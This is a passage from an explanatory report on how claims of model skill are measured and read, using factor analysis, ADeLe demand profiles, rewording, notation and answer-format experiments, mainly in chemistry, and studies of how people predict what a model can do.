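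Ilić and Gignac had expected separate factors for reasoning, quantitative knowledge, reading and writing, and knowledge of particular domains, as in the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human abilities. They couldn't get a statistical model with these factors to fit acceptably. Instead they found a factor on which every test had a high loading, and called it "Artificial General Ability". A second factor combined reading and writing with domain knowledge. The average correlation between pairs of tests was 0.73.

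Burnell and colleagues' three factors could reflect separate skills, but their results are also compatible with a general ability that affects all three, because the factors were correlated with one another and the average correlation between two tasks was 0.56. Their three-factor model also fitted poorly by the usual standards, as they expected with only 29 language models. None of these studies supports the idea that the subjects in a typical results table are independent skills.

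Factor analysis produces loadings but does not name the factors, so a researcher has to decide what the tests with high loadings have in common. Burnell and colleagues named their factors "Language modeling", "Reasoning" and "Comprehension". The "Reasoning" tests included mathematics problems, but also BBQ, a benchmark designed to detect social bias. The "Comprehension" tests covered recall of facts, summarising news articles and some logic puzzles, and the factor had a correlation of 0.70 with the logarithm of model size. "Knowledge" or even "size" might have been as good a name for it. Someone told only that a model was strong in comprehension would not know that the factor included these tests or was correlated with size.

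### When every score rises with size

The size of a language model is the number of parameters, or adjustable numbers, that its developer sets by training. Larger models tend to do better on most tests, which can make unrelated skills appear to be one. Suppose four models take a recall test and a calculation test:

| Model | Recall | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Small model 1 | 50% | 40% |
| Small model 2 | 40% | 50% |
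| Large model 1 | 90% | 80% |
| Large model 2 | 80% | 90% |

Across all four models, the correlation between the two tests is 0.88. But between models of the same size, the one that is better at recall is worse at calculation. A researcher who sampled only large models would conclude that being better at one skill goes with being worse at the other, but adding small models to the sample would make the two skills look nearly the same.

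Kearns suspected that the general factor in earlier studies mostly reflected model size, and built the structured capabilities model to separate the two. The data came from the OpenLLM Leaderboard, which publicly ranked openly available models until it closed in March 2025. Kearns used the scores of 4,395 models, ranging from under 1 billion to over 140 billion parameters, on 19 multiple-choice tasks from the BIG-Bench Hard benchmark. The tasks included spotting sarcasm, tracking objects as people swap them and working out dates, but none tested chemistry.

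Model size alone explained between 12% and 52% of the variation in scores, depending on the task. After Kearns subtracted the estimated effect of size, the average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48, so size accounts for only part of the common pattern. Models also differ in training data and tuning, either of which could affect many tests at once.

In the structured capabilities model, size influences a few capabilities, and the capabilities influence the scores. Each capability equals a constant times the log of the number of parameters, plus whatever size does not explain. Each score is a weighted sum of the capabilities plus an error specific to the task. Kearns first transformed the scores to correct for guessing and to stretch out the ends of the scale. With the stretching alone, a rise from 90% to 95% counts for nearly four times as much as a rise from 50% to 55%.

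An ordinary factor analysis of the untransformed scores gave one dominant factor with 72% of the shared variation. In the structured capabilities model, which includes model size, the three largest factors had 41%, 36% and 14%. Kearns concludes that the general factor was an illusion caused by size. But the thesis also reports a factor analysis of the transformed scores without size, and its three largest factors had 41%, 37% and 14%. The transformation therefore seems to have broken up the dominant factor, and adding size barely changed the shares. A different rotation might also have divided the variation differently. Adding size did improve two measures that balance fit against complexity, which is a reason to include it, but not evidence that models have no general ability.

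Kearns also tested how well the model predicts scores on a task it has not used. For each of the 19 tasks, Kearns estimated the capabilities from the other 18. Kearns then used the lower-scoring 80% of language models to learn how the remaining task depended on those capabilities, and predicted the scores of the top 20% on that task. The average squared error, on the transformed scale, was 1.156, compared with 1.473 for the method of Ruan and colleagues and 3.561 for predictions from model size alone.

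The structured capabilities model beat Ruan and colleagues' method on 12 of the 19 tasks, but the difference between them could easily have arisen by chance (p = 0.637). About 70% of the gap in average error comes from a single task, in which models reason about the order of events. Without that task, the average errors are about 0.89 and 0.99. All the tasks came from one benchmark and had the same answer format. The results are good evidence that a model's scores on other tasks help to predict its score on a new one, and that model size alone is a poor substitute for those scores, but weak evidence that Kearns's capabilities are the right ones.

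### Rating the questions first

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, object that factors change whenever researchers add new models to the sample. Human populations are stable enough for factor analysis to give similar results from one decade to the next, but the population of language models changes within months. Their alternative, ADeLe ("annotated demand levels"), starts with the questions. According to the *ADELE technical blog*, the team defines a moderate number of basic capabilities in advance instead of discovering them in the scores. *Nature* published the study in April 2026, but the figures given here are from the 2025 preprint.

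ADeLe rates each question on 18 dimensions. Eleven are broad abilities, such as quantitative reasoning, logical reasoning and finding the relevant information. Five are kinds of knowledge: everyday knowledge and the natural, social, formal and applied sciences. The other two are atypicality, or how unlikely the question is to have appeared elsewhere, and volume, which depends on how long a competent person would need to answer. Volume matters because a question with ten easy sums is harder to get entirely right than a question with one, though it requires no better grasp of arithmetic. A nineteenth number records how hard the answer is to guess.

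Each dimension has a rubric, which describes levels from 0 (not needed) to 5 or more and gives three example questions for each level. GPT-4o applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. The ratings for one question are its demand profile. For three items from the invented chemistry test, part of the profile might look like this:

| Item | Natural-science knowledge | Quantitative reasoning | Logical reasoning |
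|---|---|---|---|
| Give the formula of a common compound | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Find the oxygen needed to burn 16 grams of methane | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Find a molecule's structure from its spectrum | 4 | 2 | 4 |

Zhou and colleagues next run a model on the rated questions and plot its success rate against the level of each demand. For natural-science knowledge, they keep only the questions on which no other demand is rated higher, so that failures are less likely to have another cause. They then fit a curve like the one in item response theory. The model's ability on a dimension is the level at which the curve passes 50%, and its abilities on all 18 dimensions form its ability profile.

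Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, had an ability of 4.3 in natural-science knowledge. It correctly answered 62% of the 3,785 questions used for that curve. If the benchmark contained many more copies of the level-5 questions, the model's accuracy would fall below 40%, but its success rate at each level and its ability would stay the same.

An evaluator can compare a model's profile with a question's. If the invented model had abilities of 4.5 in natural-science knowledge, 3.5 in quantitative reasoning and 3 in logical reasoning, the evaluator would expect it to succeed on the first two items and probably fail on the third because of the reasoning it requires. This comparison is more useful than the model's 30% score on spectra, which doesn't show whether the model lacks the facts or can't combine them.

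Zhou and colleagues tested such predictions on 15 models. For each model, they trained a program to estimate the model's chance of success on a question from the question's 19 numbers. They measured the program's accuracy with AUROC, the probability that it gives a higher chance of success to a random question the model got right than to a random one it got wrong. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. The programs averaged 0.84 on questions similar to those they were trained on, 0.81 on new kinds of task and 0.75 on entirely new benchmarks. A language model trained on the text of the questions did equally well on familiar material, but scored 0.79 on new tasks and fell much further on new benchmarks.

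This is considerable progress on finding features that make questions hard for AI models without looking at the models' scores, a problem that Voudouris and colleagues treat as largely unsolved. But the program ranked about one pair in four wrongly on new benchmarks, and its accuracy fell most for reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Good predictions also don't show that models have 18 separate abilities, because Zhou and colleagues got comparable results with 11 broader dimensions, and even with the six most informative ones.

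The highest abilities in a profile are less certain than the others. The best models' success rates were still well above 0% on level-5 questions, so an ability above 5 is an extrapolation. To fit the curves, Zhou and colleagues assumed that success would fall to zero at level 20, and gave this assumption half the total weight. A different assumption could change how far ahead the best models appear to be.

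### What the ratings show about benchmarks

Zhou and colleagues also use the demand profiles to check what a benchmark measures. A benchmark should include a range of levels on the ability it is named after (they call this sensitivity) and should not depend heavily on other abilities (specificity). Many of the 20 benchmarks lacked sensitivity or specificity. A set of Chinese civil service exam questions meant to measure logical reasoning also made considerable demands on nearly every other dimension. Three tests of reasoning about time had such a narrow range of levels that they could hardly distinguish a good model from a very good one.

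Some specialised tests, including the chemistry benchmark ChemLLMBench, did make high demands on the relevant knowledge. Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026) therefore goes too far in summarising the results as a finding that current benchmarks "do not measure what they claim to measure". A chemistry test that also requires arithmetic and careful reading isn't necessarily flawed, since real chemistry requires them too. These other demands become a problem when an author attributes every failure to a lack of chemistry knowledge.

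The same article shows how levels can settle a dispute. Researchers have disagreed for years about whether AI models can reason. According to Cambridge Judge Business School, both sides were partly right, because some had used tests of basic problem-solving and others had used tests of advanced logic. "Skilled at chemistry" can cause the same disagreement if one author means first-year exercises and another means research problems.

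### When nearly every question needs the same ability

*Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks* (Prunty, Tešić and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar method to jobs. It starts with a different list of 18 capabilities, such as planning, working memory and understanding other people. GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 3 Flash separately rated about 19,500 questions from 22 benchmarks.

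The second set of ratings exposed disagreements that could not have been seen with only one rater. Prunty and colleagues dropped two of the capabilities, attention with self-control and remembering to do things later, because the two models' ratings on them were almost unrelated. The correlations for the other 16 ranged from 0.38 to 0.81, and the two raters differed by no more than one level on at least 74% of questions. Each model also rated some capabilities higher than the other did. For example, GPT-4o gave higher ratings for mental flexibility, and Gemini gave higher ones for factual memory.

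ADeLe's ratings have better support from human raters. Five people applied the rubrics to a sample and agreed on shared ratings, which had an average correlation of 0.86 with GPT-4o's. Prunty and colleagues argue that using a language model to rate tests for language models is less circular than it sounds, because people wrote the rubrics and the model only applies them. GPT-4o could still make systematic mistakes. If it missed a difficult step in a spectrum problem, it would probably rate the problem too low, and other models' failures on it would look like a lack of ability at that lower level.

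Skills are also difficult to separate because hard questions tend to be hard in several ways at once. Prunty and colleagues merged the remaining 16 capabilities into eight because their demands rose and fell together across the questions. They point out that abilities with similar demand patterns may still be distinct. If every spectrum problem that requires difficult reasoning also requires specialised knowledge, no analysis of the models' answers can separate reasoning from knowledge. An evaluator would need new questions, such as spectrum problems that supply all the relevant facts.

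This affected language ability most. Every question required it, but 97% required it only at level 1 or 2. Success on such questions shows that a model has a basic command of language, but gives very little evidence of how much more it has. Failure is also hard to interpret, since every question requires other abilities too. The same was true to a lesser extent of factual memory and of combining information. In a chemistry test, almost every item requires some reading and some knowledge of formulas, so the results would be a poor measure of either.

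Prunty and colleagues invented 20 artificial test-takers with known abilities, simulated their answers, and tried to work out the abilities from the answers. The results depended on how abilities combine. Suppose a model's knowledge exceeds what a question demands by 2 units, but its skill at calculation falls short by 1. If strengths made up for weaknesses, the average margin of 0.5 would give about a 62% chance of success, leaving out a constant that applies to every question. If only the weakest ability counted, the chance would be about 27%. Prunty and colleagues chose a formula in between, which gives about 41%.

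The correlation between the true and estimated language abilities was 0.67 with simple averaging and 0.90 with the intermediate formula. But Prunty and colleagues used the same formula to generate the answers and to analyse them. They acknowledge that this shows only that the method works if the formula is right, and that nobody has yet checked whether real models' abilities combine this way.

They then profiled six AI systems from Google and OpenAI. The systems had similar strengths and weaknesses, with factual memory, language and social understanding near the top and reasoning about objects near the bottom. To find out what jobs require, Prunty and colleagues asked 410 employees to choose the five most important capabilities for each of their main activities and divide 100 points among those five. Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked as the most suitable system for all 18 activities, which ranged from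 coding to building rapport.

One reason is that employees gave most of the weight to the same few capabilities, such as planning, memory and language, whatever the activity. The activities may differ more in practice than these ratings suggest. Employees rated how important each capability was, not how much of it the work required, so the results compare systems but don't give any system's chance of success. People and models may also do the same work differently. Prunty and colleagues give the example of coding, where human programmers rely on planning, while AI systems often succeed by matching statistical patterns.

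### Chemistry as one skill

No study described here tested whether chemistry is a skill of its own. ADeLe groups it with physics, biology, astronomy and other subjects in a single dimension, knowledge of the natural sciences. A model that knew a lot of biology and little chemistry could therefore have the same ability on this dimension as one with the opposite strengths. Researchers could add a dimension for chemical knowledge to Zhou and colleagues' rubrics, but they would still have to show that it predicts something that general scientific knowledge does not.

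A direct test would check convergent and discriminant validity by running many models, including many of similar size, on several chemistry benchmarks by different makers and on benchmarks in physics and history. If the chemistry scores agreed as closely with the physics scores as with one another, the results would support a claim about science but not one about chemistry in particular. Until someone runs such a test, a report can give a score for chemistry as a subject, but has little basis for describing chemistry as a single ability that a model has more or less of.

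Even a strong result would not show how good any model is, because correlations only compare models with one another. Suppose three models score 95%, 85% and 75% on recall, and 30%, 20% and 10% on spectra. The correlation between recall and spectra is 1, so a factor analysis would treat them as one ability, yet all three models would fail most spectrum problems. A report that called the best of them skilled at chemistry because chemistry forms a single factor would mislead anyone who needed to identify an unknown sample.

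There is also some evidence that the parts of a chemistry score have different causes. In Zhou and colleagues' results, knowledge depended mainly on a model's size, while quantitative and logical reasoning improved most in reasoning models. A large model and a smaller reasoning model could therefore get the same total in different ways. For example, a reasoning model with 50 correct answers on recall, 28 on calculation and 6 on spectra would match the invented model's total of 84. With the laboratory's weights, however, it would score about 75%, compared with 58% for the invented model.

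## Experiments that keep the name of a task and change the task

An evaluator can give the same model two versions of each item that share a category label but differ in one respect, such as the wording or the answer format. If the model does much worse on one version, a report that gives only the label leaves out something that affects the result.

### The same 100 items, reworded

Suppose a chemist rewrites every item in the invented chemistry test without changing what it asks. "How many grams of oxygen does it take to burn 16 grams of methane?" becomes "A burner consumes 16 grams of methane. What mass of oxygen does it use?" The model answered 84 of the original items correctly, but it answers only 66 of the new ones. Because each new item has a partner, the chemist can also see which results changed:

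| | Reworded item right | Reworded item wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original item right | 62 | 22 | 84 |
| Original item wrong | 4 | 12 | 16 |
| Total | 66 | 34 | 100 |

The 74 items with the same result both times don't help to show which version is harder. The other 26 do. If the wording made no difference, each of these would be as likely to be a gain as a loss, so the chemist would expect about 13 of each. A test that Quinn McNemar published in 1947 compares the b losses with the c gains:

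(b − c)² / (b + c) = (22 − 4)² / 26 ≈ 12.5

By chance alone, the statistic would exceed 3.84 about 5% of the time and reach 12.5 about once in 2,400 times. The fall of 18 points has a 95% interval of roughly 9 to 27 points. The two total scores are not enough for this calculation. If the model had lost 34 items and gained 16, it would still have scored 84 and then 66, but the statistic would be only 6.5.

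The model scored lower with the second set of wordings, but the result doesn't show why. The chemist may have made some items ambiguous, or the model may have seen the original wordings in training. So 66 is no more the model's true score than 84 is. Some answers would also have changed without any rewording, and running the original items twice would show how many.

*ChemDIRT* (Inae, Gunn and colleagues, 2026) varied the wording of real chemistry questions. In one task, models had to say whether a compound failed clinical trials because it was toxic. Over several equivalent wordings, a chemistry model called ChemR averaged 46.5%, with a standard deviation of 18 points. Another chemistry model, ChemLLM, scored 90.5% and a version of DeepSeek-R1 scored 9.5%, both with no variation. These two scores add up to 100%, so each of the two models probably gave a single answer to all 148 questions,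 and ChemLLM's was correct for most of them. A score that stays the same when questions are reworded is therefore not enough to show skill.

### Choosing an answer and producing one

In a multiple-choice test, a model can guess or rule out wrong options. In *From Small to Large* (2026), 12 models answered 2,576 medical questions with and without the options, and accuracy was 31.3 points lower without them. The drop was similar across models. The reported t-statistic of 23.1 implies a standard deviation of about 5 points. If each question has four options, blind guessing can add at most 25 points, so the models probably also used the options as clues. Models trained on medical data depended on the options more than general models did. The options also made small models look closer to large ones.

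The effect is smaller on GPQA-Diamond, which includes chemistry. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) tested 11 leading models on its questions with and without the answer options. Removing the options lowered the average score from 66% to 51% and the best score from 91% to 77%. Guessing could explain most of the fall in the average, because a model that knew 51% of the answers and guessed the rest from four options would score about 63%. It explains less of the fall in the best score, because the same calculation raises 77% to only 83%. A panel of five language models marked the open answers and counted ties as wrong, so strict marking may account for some of the difference.

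Options help with calculations in another way, because a model that mistakenly gets 60 grams of oxygen can choose the nearest option, 64. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) compares choosing an answer with writing a program to compute it. Scores were 12 to 39 points lower for computing, even after a correction for guessing and with any computed answer within 20% counted as right. The range is wide partly because it includes results with and without items that had faulty answer keys.

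The effect may be smaller for simple recall. In *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), five models scored 9.2 points higher on multiple-choice versions of MMLU questions than on open-ended versions, but the two formats gave similar results on a set of factual questions about AI. That set had only ten questions, which is too few to rule out a modest difference.

Answer options can also mislead a model. *LongAudioSpan* (2026) compares five models' multiple-choice and open answers to the same questions about long audio recordings. In 19% of pairs, the model succeeded only in multiple choice, and in 6% only in its open answer. It passed both in 21% and failed both in 15%. In the remaining 39%, the open answer earned partial credit. On one question, all five models gave the right answer in their own words, but four then chose a more dramatic wrong option.

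### One molecule in several notations

Besides a SMILES string and a systematic name, which both describe its structure, a drug has a common name. For example, 2-acetyloxybenzoic acid is aspirin. Saadi and Wang (2026), in *Same molecule, Different Knowledge*, asked seven openly available models the same questions about 896 approved drugs in each notation. These are the results for ChemDFM-v2.0-14B, a model specialised for chemistry:

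| Question | Common name | Systematic name | SMILES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which condition does it treat? | 38.8% | 2.2% | 2.1% |
| Does it contain a benzene ring? | 76.7% | 93.2% | 94.6% |
| How many nitrogen atoms does it have? | 41.6% | 70.3% | 59.6% |

Which notation is harder depends on the question. On the first question, the model answered correctly for 333 drugs only when given the common name and for 4 only when given the SMILES string. On the second, it answered correctly for 37 only when given the name and for 198 only when given the SMILES string. Saadi and Wang found differences in the same directions for all seven models, and by a slightly more conservative version of McNemar's test, the differences were far larger than chance would plausibly produce.

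The model could write the correct common name for 62 of the drugs when given their SMILES strings, so failure to recognise the strings does not fully explain its errors. It identified what 25 of these 62 drugs treat when given their names, but only 2 when given the strings. The summary "The model knows what common drugs treat" would mislead anyone who works with structures.

All three notations identify the same molecule, but the task changes with the notation. To count nitrogen atoms, a model given a SMILES string has to read the string, while a model given a common name has to remember the structure. A description such as "questions about 896 drugs" covers both tasks without showing how they differ.

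Notation still mattered for GPT-5, a newer model than those seven. In *Molecular Representations for Large Language Models*, Runcie, Imrie and Deane (2026) asked GPT-5 to count the bonds on the shortest path between the two halogen atoms, such as chlorine or bromine, in each of 2,919 molecules. GPT-5 was right 92.2% of the time with SMILES, 82.7% with systematic names, and 98.5% with MolJSON, the researchers' own format, which lists every atom and bond. GPT-5 ran at a low reasoning setting and without tools, so these are not its best possible scores.

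Writing a notation can be much harder than reading it. GPT-5 converted SMILES to MolJSON correctly for 92.3% of molecules, but to systematic names for only 43.5%. So it could usually work out the structure, even when it couldn't name it. In *ChemInsight*, models given common names produced the right systematic name 44.5% to 78.8% of the time and the right SMILES string 29.4% to 56.6% of the time.

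*Rethinking Molecular Text Representations for LLMs* (Raja, Morris and Chai, 2026) compared nine notations on 16 models and found none that was best for every task, so an evaluator can't solve the problem by using one notation for everything. When GPT-5.4-Mini counted the places where a molecule can form hydrogen bonds, its accuracy was 81% with SMILES and 98% with CML, an older format that lists atoms and bonds. But all 16 models did best with systematic names when matching a molecule to a written description. The models specialised for chemistry did well with SMILES and much worse with formats that list atoms and bonds, so a test that used only SMILES would make their skill look broader than it is.

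A task can also change when its problems are shown as pictures instead of text. *SEAM* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) gave 21 models 3,200 problems in chemistry, chess, music and graph theory, each as text and as a diagram with the same information. GPT-5 scored 80.4% on the text and 63.2% on the diagrams, and gave the same answer to both versions only 62.7% of the time. These figures combine the four subjects, so the gap for chemistry alone may be larger or smaller.

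### Old problems and new ones

Novelty is harder to test with pairs of tasks, because an old exam and a new one differ in more than age. One solution is to make new versions of old problems. Mirzadeh and colleagues did this for school arithmetic in the GSM-Symbolic benchmark by changing the names and numbers. *Robustness of Neurosymbolic Reasoners on First-Order Logic Problems* (2025) summarises the result as a drop in performance of about 4% when the numbers changed.

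At least one newer model loses less accuracy. Kutakh (2026), in *Reasoning, Code, or Both?*, tested Claude Haiku 4.5 on 1,000 pairs from the same dataset. When the model reasoned in ordinary language, its accuracy fell by 1.3 points, and 1.8% of the problems went from right to wrong. If that is a share of all 1,000, 18 problems went from right to wrong and 5 from wrong to right, and McNemar's statistic is 13² / 23, or about 7.3. Chance would not usually produce a drop this large, but few users would notice it.

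Models' scores fall more when the problems are harder or the changes are larger. *Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness* (2025) describes tests in which researchers added extra sentences to mathematics problems. The scores of four commercial models fell by 3% to 4% on school problems and by 5% to 10% on problems from the 2025 AIME exam. For the other models, the average loss rose to about 52% as the researchers added more sentences.

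In chemistry, researchers have mostly used new exams instead of new versions of old problems. *ChemLabs on ChemO* (2025) takes its test from the 2025 International Chemistry Olympiad because problems from earlier years had circulated so widely that models had probably trained on them. The researchers searched the web for distinctive phrases from the exam and asked models to reproduce its problems. The models produced generic olympiad questions instead, so they had probably not memorised the exam, although they may have learned from similar problems.

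*ScienceArena* (2026) reports results for 14 recent models on 13 science competitions, including the 2025 and 2026 chemistry olympiads. The best models earned medal-level scores on several international exams, which is strong evidence that they can solve unfamiliar problems, but chemistry remained one of their main weaknesses. Olympiad medallists who reviewed the answers often traced failures to misread figures or inaccurate structures, and less often to missing terminology. The results don't show how much higher the models would have scored on familiar problems, because that comparison would require older exams of equal difficulty.

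Familiar problems are not always easier for models. Some models had clearly been exposed to *SWE-bench Verified*, since they could reproduce its official fixes. But *AICrypto* (2025) reports that, across 150 computer-security challenges, models tended to do worse on the 85 with published solutions than on the other 65. The two groups contain different challenges, so the 85 may be harder. *MathConstruct* (2025) avoids this problem by comparing mathematics problems with rephrased versions. Scores were very similar, except that o1-mini did about 4 points worse on the rephrased problems, a difference that was no longer significant after a correction for testing 12 models. Rephrasing tests only whether a model depends on familiar wording, so a model that had memorised the solution method would still do well.

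### Defining a concept and using it

Exams assume that a student who answers a few well-chosen questions correctly understands the concept behind them. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) argues that this assumption holds for people because they misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will define it wrongly and write haikus with the wrong syllable counts. A correct definition is therefore good evidence that a person can use the concept.

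Mancoridis and colleagues formalize the idea. Let f* be the correct interpretation of a concept, and F_h the set of interpretations that people might have. A "keystone" is a minimal set of questions for which f* is the only interpretation in F_h that gives all the correct answers. If the set of interpretations that models might have, F_l, is the same as F_h, a keystone works for models too. But F_l may contain an interpretation that agrees with f* on every keystone question and differs from it elsewhere. They call this potemkin understanding, after the false fronts known as Potemkin villages.

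An example from chemistry is the limiting reagent, the substance that runs out first in a reaction. A model might define the term correctly and then have to identify the limiting reagent when 16 grams of methane burn in 32 grams of oxygen. Burning that much methane takes 64 grams of oxygen, so oxygen runs out first. A model that picked methane because there was less of it by mass would have failed to use its own definition.

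Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. When they had defined a concept correctly, they still failed 40% of the time to produce an example that met given constraints, and 40% of the time to edit an example as instructed. They were wrong about 27% of the time when asked whether something was an example of the concept, a failure rate of 0.55 on a scale where guessing scores 1.

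One correct definition may be too little evidence of understanding, even for a person, so Mancoridis and colleagues simulated longer keystones that also required several correct classifications. This only modestly improved the chance that a model would get ten further questions right. However, ten in a row is a strict standard, which a model with 95% accuracy would meet only about 60% of the time. To address the concern that the tasks may be too hard for people as well, they give examples of mistakes that nobody who understood the concept would make, but scores from a group of people would have been stronger evidence.

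None of the concepts came from chemistry, and all seven models now have successors, so the failure rates may not apply to a current chemistry model. Still, the experiment gives a reason to test defining a concept separately from applying it. In the invented test, some of the 57 correct recall answers might be definitions of concepts that the model can't apply.

### From written answers to laboratory work

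A model that applies every concept correctly on paper may still be of limited help at a laboratory bench. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. One group of 76 could use the internet without AI, while the other 77 could use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, chosen for their scores on biology benchmarks. For eight weeks, participants worked without instruction on five tasks, including measuring small volumes of liquid and a core sequence of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus.

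In the AI group, 4 people (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with 5 (6.6%) in the group without AI. Two more successes would have put the AI group ahead. The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. If 6.6% of novices succeed without AI, this interval is consistent with a success rate with AI of about 1.6% to 17%.

Hong and colleagues planned the trial for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. They observed much lower rates, and they estimate that at those rates the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The trial therefore did not show that AI has no effect.

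Other results suggest a modest benefit. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the other group, though this difference was not quite significant either. More people in the AI group also reached 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. The researchers also analyzed all the tasks together and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They added this analysis because so few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than a planned analysis would be.

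This experiment tested people using models, so success also depended on what participants asked, whether they noticed bad advice, and how well they handled the equipment. A novice could have failed despite perfect instructions, or succeeded by ignoring wrong ones. Four in ten people in the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. In the chat records, the models themselves often suggested incorrect DNA sequences and materials for the assembly task. An experienced biologist might have caught these errors and got more from the same models, and newer models might make fewer of them.

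The trial also doesn't show how well a model's exam scores predict its professional work, and neither do the experiments on format, notation and novelty. The losses in those experiments are therefore not estimates of how much a model's performance would drop from an exam to a job.

### When the test conditions are at fault

A developer may respond to a poor result by saying that the model has the competence but did not show it because the test conditions were unsuitable. Sometimes this is clearly right. For example, a molecule can have several valid systematic names, but earlier benchmarks usually accepted only the one in a particular database, so a model could lose marks for an unconventional but unambiguous name without having misunderstood the molecule. *Assessing the Chemical Intelligence of Large Language Models* proposes to accept any name that a standard program can convert back to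 the right structure.

The drug experiment is less straightforward. When Saadi and Wang added the common name to the SMILES string, ChemDFM-v2.0-14B named the right condition for 36.3% of the drugs instead of 2.1%. Across six models, adding the name recovered 92% to 99% of the accuracy lost without it. The models evidently contained the relevant information but didn't use it when the name was missing. However, the name also added information in most cases, because the models could produce it themselves for at most 12% of the drugs. A chemist who could give a model only the structure would still get a wrong answer nearly every time.

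Saadi and Wang also told the models not to explain their answers and limited them to 40 tokens (words or pieces of words). A model that reasoned at length might first work out the name and then recall what the drug treats. Room to reason would probably have helped these models very little, since they could rarely find the name, but it might help a newer one.

*Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026), a survey, mentions a study in which reasoning models' accuracy collapsed as puzzles became more complex, and a criticism by Lawsen that the study's design may have been unfair to the models. Such disputes can last a long time if nobody repeats the test, so the best response is to run the same items again with the disputed condition changed.

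For the invented test, suppose the developer says the reworded items were unclear because they asked for a mass without naming a unit. The chemist adds "in grams" to both versions. If the model then solves 17 of the 22 items it had failed after the rewording, and still solves the others, most of the drop came from the missing unit. If it still fails all 22, the developer needs another explanation. Even if the missing unit explains most of the drop, staff who forget to name the unit will get the lower success rate, so a buyer would need to know both results.

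## What readers infer from a claim of skill

Most people who read an evaluation report want to use the model for something the evaluation did not test, so they have to infer from the report's claims how well the model will do. Researchers have run several experiments on how people guess what else a model can do, but the participants usually saw a model's answers instead of a report.

### From one answer to another question

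In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) call the rule behind these guesses the human generalisation function. It takes a question, a model's answer to it, and a second question, and outputs the probability a person assigns to the model answering the second question correctly.

To measure it, they asked people online how likely a language model was to answer a particular question correctly. They then showed each person how a model had answered a different question and asked for a new estimate. They never named the model, so its reputation could not affect the estimates.

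The questions came from 79 tasks in MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing the first answer did not change people's estimates for the second. Vafa and colleagues therefore trained a program to find pairs that were more likely to change people's minds, and used more of these in later rounds. They collected 18,972 judgements in all.

The changes were fairly predictable. A version of BERT, given both questions and whether the first answer was right, predicted whether people would change their estimates with an AUROC of 0.81, where guessing scores 0.5. A formula that used only whether the first answer was right scored 0.60, and adding whether the two questions belonged to the same task raised this to 0.69. People therefore seem to consider a question's content as well as its category. But the test pairs came from the two extremes of the program's own ranking,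 so ordinary pairs would probably be harder to predict.

BERT's predictions also suggest that people learn more from failures than from successes. Across 10,000 random pairs, it predicted an average 46% chance that a wrong answer would change someone's estimate, compared with 32% for a right answer. In one example, a wrong answer about chemistry was very likely to affect expectations about a question on metabolism. In another, a right answer to a simple question about colour had little effect on expectations about a complex chemistry question, but a wrong answer was more likely to affect them.

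### How a better model can do worse in use

Which questions people give a model depends on what they think it can do. The model's performance in use is the share of those questions it answers correctly. A benchmark fixes the mix of questions in advance, but the mix a person asks can change from one model to another.

Suppose a rival to the invented model gets 90% of recall questions and 10% of spectrum problems right. A chemist sees it fail a spectrum problem and uses it only for recall, so 90% of the answers she gets are correct. She then sees the invented model solve a spectrum problem, and gives it equal numbers of recall questions and spectrum problems. It gets 95% of the recall questions and 30% of the spectrum problems right, or about 63% overall. The invented model is better at both tasks, but a smaller share of its answers are correct because half of the questions she gives it are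 spectrum problems.

Whether she is worse off depends on what a wrong answer costs. If she can easily check each proposed structure, solving three in ten may be a real help. Vafa and colleagues include this cost in their measure. If y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and b is a person's confidence in the model, the score for one question is

yb + α(1 − y)(1 − b),

where α is the weight on wrong answers. Each α corresponds to someone who uses the model only when their confidence is at least α / (1 + α). This threshold is 50% when α is 1, and 99% when α is 99. The researchers average the scores and rescale them to lie between 0 and 1.

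In a comparison of eight models, GPT-4 had the highest score at the 50% threshold, 0.569, and the lowest at the 99% threshold, 0.379. The researchers conclude that when mistakes are costly, more capable models can do worse on the questions people choose for them.

The evidence for GPT-4's last place is weak. The best model at the 99% threshold scored only 0.392, the comparison used 500 sampled pairs of questions, and the confidence figures were BERT's estimates of what people would think. The scores better support a more general conclusion, that people were apparently poor at foreseeing which questions a model would fail. At the 99% threshold, the scores depend almost entirely on how much people doubt the answers that turn out to be wrong. A score of 0.38 or 0.39 means that people would have given those answers about a 60% chance of being right, and this was true of all eight models.

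Some of the failures would have surprised almost anyone. Llama-2 70B, an older Meta model, correctly tracked players who swapped positions in a football puzzle, then failed a puzzle with nearly the same wording. People who had seen the first answer had become more confident that the model would get the second one right. All eight models now have successors that may not make such mistakes, so the ranking is mainly of historical interest.

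### Later experiments

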